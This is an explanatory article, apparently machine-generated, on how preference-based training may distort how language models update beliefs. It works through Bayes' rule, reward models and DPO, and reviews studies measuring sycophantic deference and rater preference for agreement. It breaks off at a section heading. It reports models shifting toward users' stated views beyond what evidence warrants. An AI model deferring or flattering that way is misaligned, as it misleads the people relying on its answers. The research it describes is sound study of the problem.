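# How preference-based training shapes the way language models update their beliefs

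## Beliefs, evidence and training on preferences

Preference-based training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model using comparisons between answers. People, or other language models used in their place, compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the preferred one. Developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This training is one of the standard steps in turning a program that continues text into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT.

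An assistant must also handle new information during a conversation, such as a document, a search result or an objection. Any of these may change the probability the model gives to a claim, which is called "updating". Training on preferences might distort updating, because people may prefer answers that agree with them. But the model learned a great deal from ordinary text before this training, so a fault in the finished assistant may predate it.

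Suppose a user asks whether the Danube flows through Bucharest, and the assistant correctly answers that it does not. The user replies that they think it does, but gives no reason. The assistant should become somewhat less confident, because the user may know something and the reply is therefore some evidence. It should not switch to the user's answer unless the user is very reliable on such questions. Given an estimate of that reliability, probability theory determines how much the assistant's confidence should change.

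### What counts as a model's belief

Here, a model's belief in a claim means either the probability it states when asked for a number or the probability it gives to the tokens (words or word fragments) of an answer, such as "Yes" as opposed to "No". The word "belief" implies nothing about the model's inner states.

Philosophers have reason to be wary of treating a language model's token probabilities as strengths of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that these probabilities concern the next token, whereas strength of belief, in the ordinary philosophical sense, concerns how hard a belief is to give up when new evidence comes in. Getting from one to the other takes an extra step, which the paper then looks for.

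There is evidence that the probability a model states is a good guide to its other responses, at least in strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then inferred a single hidden number per case from some of a model's responses and tested whether it predicted the rest. For the most capable models it did, and the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. In weak models the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

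A model's stated probabilities can be a good measure of its beliefs and still be noisy. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder tested for this noise, about half the variation in the stated probability for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. The probabilities also don't have to be perfectly consistent with one another to be meaningful. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that do not form a consistent set of probabilities.

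### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the belief that should follow from a prior belief and a piece of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the belief before the evidence and the posterior is the belief after it. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

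Suppose an assistant assigns a prior probability of 0.20 to the claim that the Danube flows through Bucharest, so its prior odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. A user who is right 60% of the time on yes/no questions, whichever answer is true, then asserts the claim. The user would assert it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of about 0.27. The assistant should be slightly less sure that the claim is false, but should still answer no.

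Now suppose the assistant's belief jumps from 0.20 to 0.70. Its odds have gone from 0.25 to 2.33, so the model has treated the remark as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9. That ratio would be correct for a user who is right 90% of the time. For the same prior, the right posterior depends on the user's reliability as follows.

| How often the user is right | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
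|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.96 |

An assistant that drops its answer in this exchange is therefore behaving as if the user were right more than 80% of the time.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The weight of a piece of evidence is the amount it changes the log-odds of a claim. At its proper value, the remark has a weight of 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 1.5), but the model that updated too much gave it a weight of 2.2. Weights allow a fair comparison between updates that start from different probabilities. A move from 0.20 to 0.27 and a move from 0.80 to 0.86 are the same response to the same evidence, because each adds about 0.41 to the log-odds.

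The hard part of applying Bayes' rule is estimating the likelihood ratio, which the rule leaves to judgement. A user who objects may know more about rivers than the average user. If they give a reason, it is further evidence and should be weighed separately. If they only repeat themselves more firmly, they add very little, because someone who was wrong the first time would probably repeat the error too. Bayes' rule therefore allows a model to give way to a user, but only as far as the user's words are evidence about the claim.

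### From text prediction to a finished assistant

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict each next token from the ones before. The resulting base model does not behave like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. A base model still responds to objections in some way, because ordinary text contains many arguments and concessions. Its belief after the user's remark about the Danube reflects, in part, how written exchanges of that kind tend to continue.

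The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still predicts tokens, but now on example conversations that show an assistant answering well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set the pattern that later training recipes build on. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the SFT data contained about 13,000 prompts. The model can learn habits of conceding or standing firm at this stage by imitating the examples, before anyone has compared two answers.

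OpenAI's contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of answers to compare. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Developers then train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

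P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) on average over the pairs. Only the difference between scores matters. A difference of 0 means an even split among raters, 0.41 means that 60% prefer A, and 2.2 means that 90% do.

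Those figures are the same as in the Danube example because a difference in reward is also measured in log-odds. But the odds in the reward model are that a rater will prefer one answer to another, not that a claim is true, as in Bayes' rule.

With a reward model in hand, developers optimise the language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective has two parts:

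maximise (average reward) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the starting model is normally the SFT model. The penalty is used because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data. Without it, the language model could drift towards strange answers that score well, or produce only a few of them repeatedly.

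This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their point of departure. Write π₀ for the starting model's probabilities and π for those of the optimal model. For any two answers to a prompt,

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp[(r(A) − r(B))/β]

The new odds are again the old odds times a factor. With β = 0.1, a 60% preference among raters gives a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Actual training usually stops well short of the exact solution, but the formula shows that a modest majority among raters can become a strong preference in the model.

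Rafailov and colleagues used the same equation to take a shortcut. Solved for the reward, it expresses the difference between two scores through the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to the two answers. The awkward normalising term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons:

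−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling of fresh answers during training. It still fits the same statistical model to the same comparisons, so bias among the raters can also affect the language model it trains.

A further stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, uses a program instead of raters. The program checks the result, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and the reward depends on whether it is correct. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 checkable prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied far more on the checkable stage for its reasoning model R1, and finished with a round that combined checkable rewards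 with preference reward models. In principle, a checker would penalize an assistant for giving in to an objection about the Danube, provided the training prompts included objections.

Training recipes have since become more complicated. According to Lambert, several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one. The leading laboratories do not publish full details. A "tuned model" here means any model that has been through SFT and whatever training followed. It may therefore have had preference training once, many times, or alternating with other kinds of training, and an outsider who finds a fault in how it updates its beliefs often cannot tell which stage caused it.

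### What the rater sees

Raters judge finished replies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors score each reply's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes/no questions on eleven other points, including whether it followed the instruction, contained a hallucination, gave harmful advice or expressed an opinion. No item on the form covered how much a belief changed. OpenAI also told the contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness when labelling training data, but reversed these priorities for its final evaluations.

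It would be difficult to ask raters to judge how far a model should change its belief. Suppose they compare two replies to the user who believes that the Danube runs through Bucharest. One reply thanks the user and agrees, and the other says that the river passes well to the south. A rater who knows some geography, or looks it up, can tell which reply is right. But the rater does not see that the model's belief was 0.20 before the objection, and so cannot judge whether it should have risen to 0.27 or 0.70. If the question has no settled answer, the rater cannot check whether the reply is correct either.

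The format of the data further limits what it can teach a model. Lambert notes that raters usually give a preference only on the last turn of a conversation, and that the answer they choose is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. Some projects let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, but commonly keep only the choice itself for training. Who should do the rating is also an open question, because a person who wrote the objection and then picks the winning reply is judging responses to their own opinion.

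### Three suspected distortions

Deference is moving toward a claim because someone in the prompt asserts it. It becomes a distortion when the model moves further than that person's reliability warrants. Recency is the tendency to give the latest message more weight than it would have received earlier in the conversation. Unequal updating is responding more strongly to evidence on one side of a question than to equally strong evidence on the other.

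Deference is related to sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user more than the evidence warrants, and to capitulation, which means dropping an earlier answer when the user objects.

An assistant may show any of these distortions for reasons other than preference training, since models update imperfectly even when there is no user to please. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models across families and release years failed to update accurately when they answered without first writing out their reasoning, even on a problem where a simple formula gives the posterior. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a coefficient for scoring such failures, one of several measures now in use. To attribute a distortion to preference training, researchers have to show that it grows between the base model and its tuned versions, or between one training stage and the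 next.

More deference to users can make a model's updating better or worse. *BASIL* (2025), which presents a framework for separating sycophancy from rational updating, found that models' posteriors shifted strongly when the user stated a belief, compared with when the belief was a third party's or no belief was given. This pushed models that already updated too much further from the Bayesian answer. It could bring models that updated too little closer to that answer, but through deference rather than better use of the evidence.

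## How belief updating in a language model is measured

The simplest test of updating is to object to a model's answers and count how often it changes them. Many studies of sycophancy do this, but the count includes both warranted and unwarranted changes.

In the earlier example, the user is right 60% of the time, so their assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A model whose belief in the user's claim was 0.45 should move to 0.55, so Bayes' rule requires its answer to change from no to yes. Another model moves from 0.05 to 0.45. It still answers no and is left out of the count of changed answers, although it has treated the remark as evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 15.

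Checking whether a model's new answer is correct only partly shows whether it updated well. *BASIL* points out that a drop in accuracy reflects only switches to wrong answers, and that measuring accuracy requires an agreed answer, which many moral questions lack. A model can also update sensibly and still end up wrong, because good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion. Researchers therefore need a numerical measure of the model's belief before and after it sees the evidence, and a standard for how much the belief should have changed.

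### The posterior that a model's own numbers imply

Katherine Atwell and colleagues, who devised the *BASIL* framework, take the standard from the model itself. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, they ask the model for five probabilities:

- the prior, P(X)
- the probability of the evidence, P(E)
- the posterior, P(X given E)
- the likelihood, P(E given X)
- the alternative likelihood, P(E given not-X)

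The prior and the two likelihoods are enough to determine what the posterior should be:

implied posterior = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not-X) × (1 − P(X))]

This is Bayes' rule again, written for probabilities instead of odds. The denominator is P(E), calculated from the model's other answers, so the model doesn't need to estimate it directly. The model's Bayesian error is the gap between the posterior it states and the one this formula gives, and it can be calculated without knowing whether X is true.

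The researchers ask for the posterior under three conditions. In the neutral condition, the model is told to suppose that E is the case. In the third-party condition, it is told that a person with a common first name believes X because of E. In the user condition, the word "I" replaces the name. The third-party condition is a control. Anyone's opinion may be some evidence, so a shift away from the neutral answer doesn't establish sycophancy. If the model's answer shifts more when the user holds the belief than when a third party holds it for the same reason, the extra shift comes from the speaker being the user.

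In one of the moral cases, Anna skips her friend's wedding because it is too far away. The evidence is that she supports three children and cannot take more days off work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's prior for the action being moral is 0.40, and its probability for the evidence is 0.30 if the action is moral and 0.10 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the odds from 0.67 to 2 and gives an implied posterior of 0.67. Two models with these same numbers could still output different posteriors.

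| Stated posterior | Neutral | Third party's opinion | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The log-odds rise by about 0.7 in both models from the neutral condition to the user's opinion, and about 0.55 of that comes from replacing the stranger with the user, so the two models are equally deferential. But A had already moved past the correct value of 0.67, so deference increases its error from 0.08 to 0.19. B had not moved far enough, and deference brings it to exactly 0.67. If the user had argued that Anna acted wrongly, the same deference would have pulled B away from 0.67.

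### What BASIL found

Atwell and colleagues reported results for six models, including Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the smallest, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the most recent. The models predicted how unfinished conversations would end, judged whether actions were moral, and judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable in a particular country. In the third task, the first prompt left out the country, and its name served as the evidence. A GPT-5 model wrote the evidence for the other two tasks. Human annotators rated 92% of the evidence for the moral cases and 77% of the evidence for the conversations as sound.

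Across the six models, the log-odds rose between the neutral condition and the user's opinion by 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, multiplying the odds by 1.2 and 3.2 respectively. The control condition, which attributed the opinion to a stranger, showed differences between models that would otherwise have looked alike. GPT-4o mini's log-odds rose by 0.40, but 0.32 of that rise also occurred with the stranger's opinion, so the model was mostly responding to opinions in general. The two Llama models barely responded to the stranger's opinion, so almost all of their rise depended on the opinion being the user's.

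Adding the user's opinion barely changed the average error, because increases in some cases offset decreases in others. Across the six models, the typical gap between the stated and implied posterior was about 0.30 in the neutral condition and 0.31 with the user's opinion. Where a model had already overshot and then moved further toward the user, its error grew by 0.03 to 0.21, depending on the model. The way the researchers selected these cases guaranteed an increase, so only its size is informative. Where a model had updated too little and then moved toward the user, its error fell by 0.09 to 0.36. This decrease was not guaranteed, because deferring to the user could have moved the model well past the implied posterior.

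The error measure is somewhat harsh on models because the implied posterior accounts for E but not for the opinion, so a model that rightly gave the user's opinion a little weight could look less rational. The conditions also differ in more than the speaker. The neutral prompt stipulates that E is true, while the main versions of the other two only cite E as somebody's reason. The comparison between stranger and user is therefore the study's clearest evidence of deference, since only the speaker changes. Atwell and colleagues also used the gap between stated and implied posteriors as a training signal.

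### Coherence over many pieces of evidence

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient also compares a model with its own likelihoods, but it reads them from token probabilities and doesn't ask the model for a number. Researchers can therefore apply it to base models, which may not answer such a request sensibly. Sohaib Imran and colleagues introduced it in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* For two rival possibilities, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence x, they calculate

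expected update = log [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Suppose a speaker is about to name their favourite river, either the Danube or the Rhine, and mentions that they used to walk beside it in Vienna. The expected update depends on how much more probability the model assigns to that remark if the favourite is the Danube than if it is the Rhine. The observed update is how much the remark shifts the model's odds of "Danube" against "Rhine" as the next words. The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over a large set of such cases. A perfectly Bayesian model would score 1, and a model whose updates were unrelated to its likelihoods would score about 0.

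Imran and colleagues used 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and preceding conversation, in ten categories. They tested only base models, from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. Every model scored above 0, and larger models were more coherent. Llama 3 models scored 0.66 at 1.2 billion parameters and 0.74 at 8 billion, and a small GPT-2 scored 0.48. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

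A correlation doesn't depend on scale. If a model always updated a third as much as its likelihoods implied, the correlation would still be 1. The researchers therefore also reported the gradient of observed against expected updates, which should also be 1. It was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the base models they listed, so these models updated less than half as much as their own likelihoods implied.

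Some of that shortfall may come from the method. The evidence consisted of whole phrases, which are far less probable than the short names of the possibilities, and the gradient was lowest where the evidence was least probable. The rest cannot come from preference training, because none of these models had received it. Imran and colleagues left tuned models for later work, so their study cannot show whether tuning raises or lowers coherence.

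### Checking updates against outcomes

When researchers know which claims turned out to be true, they can judge a model's updates by a different standard. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) defined a calibration slope for weights of evidence. If a model's updates are the right size, claims whose log-odds it raises by a certain amount should have actual log-odds of being true that are higher by the same amount.

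To calculate the slope, the researchers sort a model's updates by size, comparing only updates that start from similar beliefs. For each size, they find the odds that the claims were true and divide them by the odds for claims on which the model hardly moved. They then plot the logarithm of this ratio against the size of the update. The slope of the line is the measure:

slope = change in the actual log-odds of truth / change in the model's log-odds

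Suppose that half of the claims for which a model barely changed its odds were true. For another group of claims, the evidence led the model to multiply its odds by 9, a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. If 90% of that group were true, the slope is 1 and the updates were the right size. If only 60% were true, the actual log-odds rose by 0.41 and the slope is a little under 0.2. A slope below 1 means that the model overreacted. If 99% were true, the slope is about 2.1. A slope above 1 means that the model underreacted. Multiplying each update by the slope would make the updates the right size on average. Economists use a closely related coefficient to test whether forecasters overreact to news.

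This calibration slope is easily confused with the gradient that Imran and colleagues reported. Their gradient is the slope of the model's update plotted against its own likelihood ratio, and a value below 1 means that the model moved too little. The calibration slope has the model's update on the horizontal axis and what happened in the world on the vertical axis.

A model can fall below 1 on both the gradient and the calibration slope. Suppose it treats a remark as 20 times more probable if a claim is true than if it is false, which implies a weight of 3.0, but moves its log-odds by only 1.3. Its gradient is 0.43, so it has underreacted relative to its own estimate of the evidence. If the remark deserved a weight of only 0.41, the calibration slope is about 0.3, and the model has overreacted relative to the evidence's actual weight. Its estimate was too extreme, and its failure to follow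 that estimate corrected only part of the error. Igoe and colleagues found calibration slopes below 1 in every model they tested on biological hypotheses.

Measuring updates in log-odds avoids a problem that *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) identifies in other work on forecasting. In those tests, a model forecasts the same question with increasing amounts of background information, and researchers measure how quickly its forecast approaches the truth. A model that initially gives a true claim a probability of 0.90 can gain at most 0.10, while one that starts at 0.50 can gain up to 0.50. Ranking models by the rise in probability can therefore penalise those with better starting forecasts. The measured link between updating along the way and final skill became roughly three times as strong when the analysis accounted for the quality of the starting forecasts.

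### Evidence that arrives over many turns

In a real conversation, evidence arrives in pieces, with the assistant's own replies in between. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracked the beliefs of seven tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, through such conversations. It measured each belief by the probabilities the model assigned to the options in a multiple-choice question, and rotated the order of the options to cancel any preference for one position. The benchmark is unrelated to the "BayesBench score" in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), which rates how models combine cues.

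The first test has an exact solution. A model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and, as the flips come in, gives a probability that the next one will be heads. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability after t flips is

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + t)

After 8 heads in 10 flips, for example, a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior would put the probability of heads on the next flip at 9/12, or 0.75. The models generally moved their estimates in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 0.5 and the larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1. The smaller models' estimates also depended on whether the flips arrived one message at a time or all in a single prompt, even though the evidence was identical.

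In the second test, a model had to work out which of four types a film viewer belonged to from 50 ratings, then predict the viewer's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was closer than the 3-billion-parameter one to the Bayesian probabilities for the viewer's type (45 versus 61), but further from them for the predicted rating (53 versus 28). Some gap was inevitable because the Bayesian calculation used each type's full rating patterns, while the models had only averages.

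The third test is the first to involve deference. It uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In one version, the model receives the facts in order. In the other, a second language model plays the poster and relates the same facts in conversation, and the tested model replies as an adviser. The models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they were talking to the poster. This bias was strongest early on, when the facts were still ambiguous, and the larger models reduced it as evidence against the poster came in.

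By the end, conversation had made the models less accurate when the author was at fault and more accurate when the author was not. These effects nearly cancelled in most models, so comparing overall accuracy would have hidden the bias, much as average error did in BASIL.

A conversation also fills the context with the model's own earlier replies. In one case, a small Llama model assured an apologetic author that they had done nothing wrong, despite evidence to the contrary, and its later beliefs then depended partly on that assurance. A fourth test, in which models judged how urgently a patient needed care, suggests that the conversational format itself makes models' beliefs somewhat less accurate. Even when the simulated patient described every symptom accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 0.05 to 0.17 lower in conversation than when they read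 the same symptoms as a list of facts. Samanta and colleagues did not test base models, so their results cannot show whether preference training causes either effect.

### Coherent updates from bad likelihoods

BASIL and the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient test whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other. A model can pass both and still be badly wrong about how strong the evidence is. Suppose that preference training had taught a model to treat users as right 99% of the time. It would report a likelihood ratio of 99 for a user's assertion about the Danube, raise its probability from 0.20 to 0.96, and show no Bayesian error. The distortion would be in the likelihoods, which these measures take as given. The calibration slope could detect this, but only on questions with known answers.

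In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) gave models several ways of incorporating evidence into their beliefs. They measured how far each departed from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others appeared to follow a learned rule of thumb that often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world, so following them faithfully can worsen performance. Training a model to update coherently would therefore not necessarily make its beliefs more accurate.

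Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying the prior and the likelihoods themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* does this with invented classes of protein and invented laboratory tests, so that models cannot rely on remembered facts. Modern reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, calculated the posterior exactly when a formula existed, and came close without one if they could run code. BASIL told its models to reply with only a number, and several of them were small, so its error figures are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can calculate. But when researchers supply the likelihoods, the model no longer has to decide how much weight to give a user's claim, which is the step where deference would do the most harm.

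### How the question is asked

All these measures depend on getting a belief out of the model, and small changes in wording can alter the result. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and a hypothesis about it, then added one sentence that made the hypothesis more or less likely. The sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of model and settings, stated probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of the 15, they moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence began "Someone said that".

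Discounting hearsay is reasonable, but whether the discount was the right size cannot be judged from the data, because annotators recorded only the direction in which each sentence should shift belief. The discount also matters for BASIL, where the evidence was presented as a known fact in the neutral condition and as somebody's reason in the others. That difference should have made the models shift their beliefs less when an opinion was present, but they shifted them more, so the total shifts that Atwell and colleagues reported may understate how far the models deferred.

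The form of the answer also affects the results. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, fewer answers fell at the ends of the scale, but beliefs usually moved less. In BASIL, GPT-4o mini had a Bayesian error of 0.20 in the neutral condition when it was asked for a percentage, and 0.42 when it was asked how many times out of ten it would give a certain answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the order of the questions substantially changed the posteriors that two models reported.

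The probabilities a model states may also differ from its internal ones. Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' stated numbers predicted their other responses well, but this does not guarantee agreement throughout a long exchange. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to models in games with hidden information. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule considerably better than their stated beliefs did, and updating became less Bayesian as the games went on.

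Token probabilities are the natural measure of a base model's beliefs, while its tuned version can state its confidence as a number. If researchers use a different method for each, a difference between the two models may come from the method rather than the training.

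## What human raters reward

If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, a model trained on their choices may learn to move toward users' views further than the evidence warrants. Researchers have looked for this preference among raters in existing sets of comparisons and in experiments where people rate answers written for the study.

### Agreement in the comparison data

The idea that raters favour agreement owes much to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, including which was more truthful, more empathetic, better written, and closer to the beliefs that the user had stated or implied. The researchers then fitted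 a model that predicts the rater's choice from these features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

For each feature, φ is +1 if reply A has more of it, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. The feature's weight α is its effect on the log-odds that a rater prefers A. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the difference in reward written as a sum of one term per feature.

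The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

Each feature had a small effect. None changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which means going from 50% to 56%, or adding 0.24 to the log-odds. But the weights add up, so a reply with two features of that strength would win about 62% of the time against an otherwise equal reply with neither.

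Because truthfulness was a separate feature, the weight on agreement describes how raters chose between replies that GPT-4 considered equally truthful. The weight is a single average over cases where the user is right and cases where the user is wrong, so it cannot show whether raters reward agreement with false claims in particular.

Three years later, researchers at Meta addressed that gap in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), which analysed 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is an open platform where users vote between two replies, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and graded each reply on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strongly challenging the claim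 to explicitly validating it. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 275 of the 299 replies the researchers checked.

Their main measure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
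|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, which makes the gaps look smaller than the underlying preference. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The preference in the first two datasets was modest but clear, with 59% corresponding to a difference of about 0.36 in reward model score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a separate analysis of four preference datasets that found a significant but small excess of sycophancy among preferred replies.

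These gaps are raw comparisons, so other differences between the replies, such as length, could inflate or hide a preference for agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites studies finding that raters tend to pick the longer of two answers. The paper also analyzes 14,375 replies to Reddit posts by people who, in other readers' view, had behaved badly. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. If the same is true in the comparison data, a preference for length works against agreeable replies, and the raw gap understates how much raters like agreement itself.

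### When the user is wrong

A preference for agreement is a concern only when the user is mistaken, since a reply that agrees with a correct user is itself correct. The three datasets differ sharply when users are mistaken. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
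| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement more strongly than on any other kind of claim in the table. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the reply that pushed back. In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the original finding, the preference for agreement on these claims was less than a quarter of its size on valid factual ones. (The grader had a separate label for claims that rest on faith or values, so "invalid" here should mean that there was something to refute.)

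Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that people teach models to flatter them. They also used a stricter test, which flags a reply only if it fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, preferred replies were only slightly more likely to be flagged than rejected ones, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference. The researchers found other sources of pressure toward agreement, including the rubrics of automated judges and the user profiles given to an assistant as context.

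Their results do not entirely rule out preference data as a cause, because unbiased raters could still produce data that favors agreement. Suppose users are right in 80% of their claims and raters always choose the correct reply. Agreement then beats correction in 80% of comparisons. A reward model that could not tell valid claims from invalid ones would learn to score agreement higher by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. That would be a sensible estimate of the user's reliability for a typical claim, but badly wrong for the kinds of claim on which users are usually mistaken. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the general point that raters can reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward.

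Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when the false answer is as persuasive as possible. They used 266 misconceptions, sorted into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one. An easy example is that sound can travel through a vacuum, and a hard one is that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. The user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One reply agrees convincingly, another corrects the user and explains why, and a third corrects the user briefly, without an explanation.

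The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with the user's misconception above a short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it favoured the agreeing reply 45% of the time. This suggests that much of the preference for agreement over the short correction was due to the missing explanation, so raters who mark down a bare contradiction are not necessarily rewarding falsehood.

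Five crowdworkers also judged each pair of replies, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They generally preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access because the researchers wanted to know how well people supervise a model on subjects outside their expertise.

The experiment was designed to be hard for the raters. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 agreeing replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so the raters saw replies far more polished than an ordinary mistake. That selection probably also gave the agreeing replies an advantage with the Claude 2 reward model, which came from the same developer. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking, and the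 researchers warned that a few items might be true. The experiment is good evidence that raters without the relevant knowledge can fall for a persuasive falsehood, but weaker evidence of how often they do so in ordinary annotation work.

### Whose opinion is at stake

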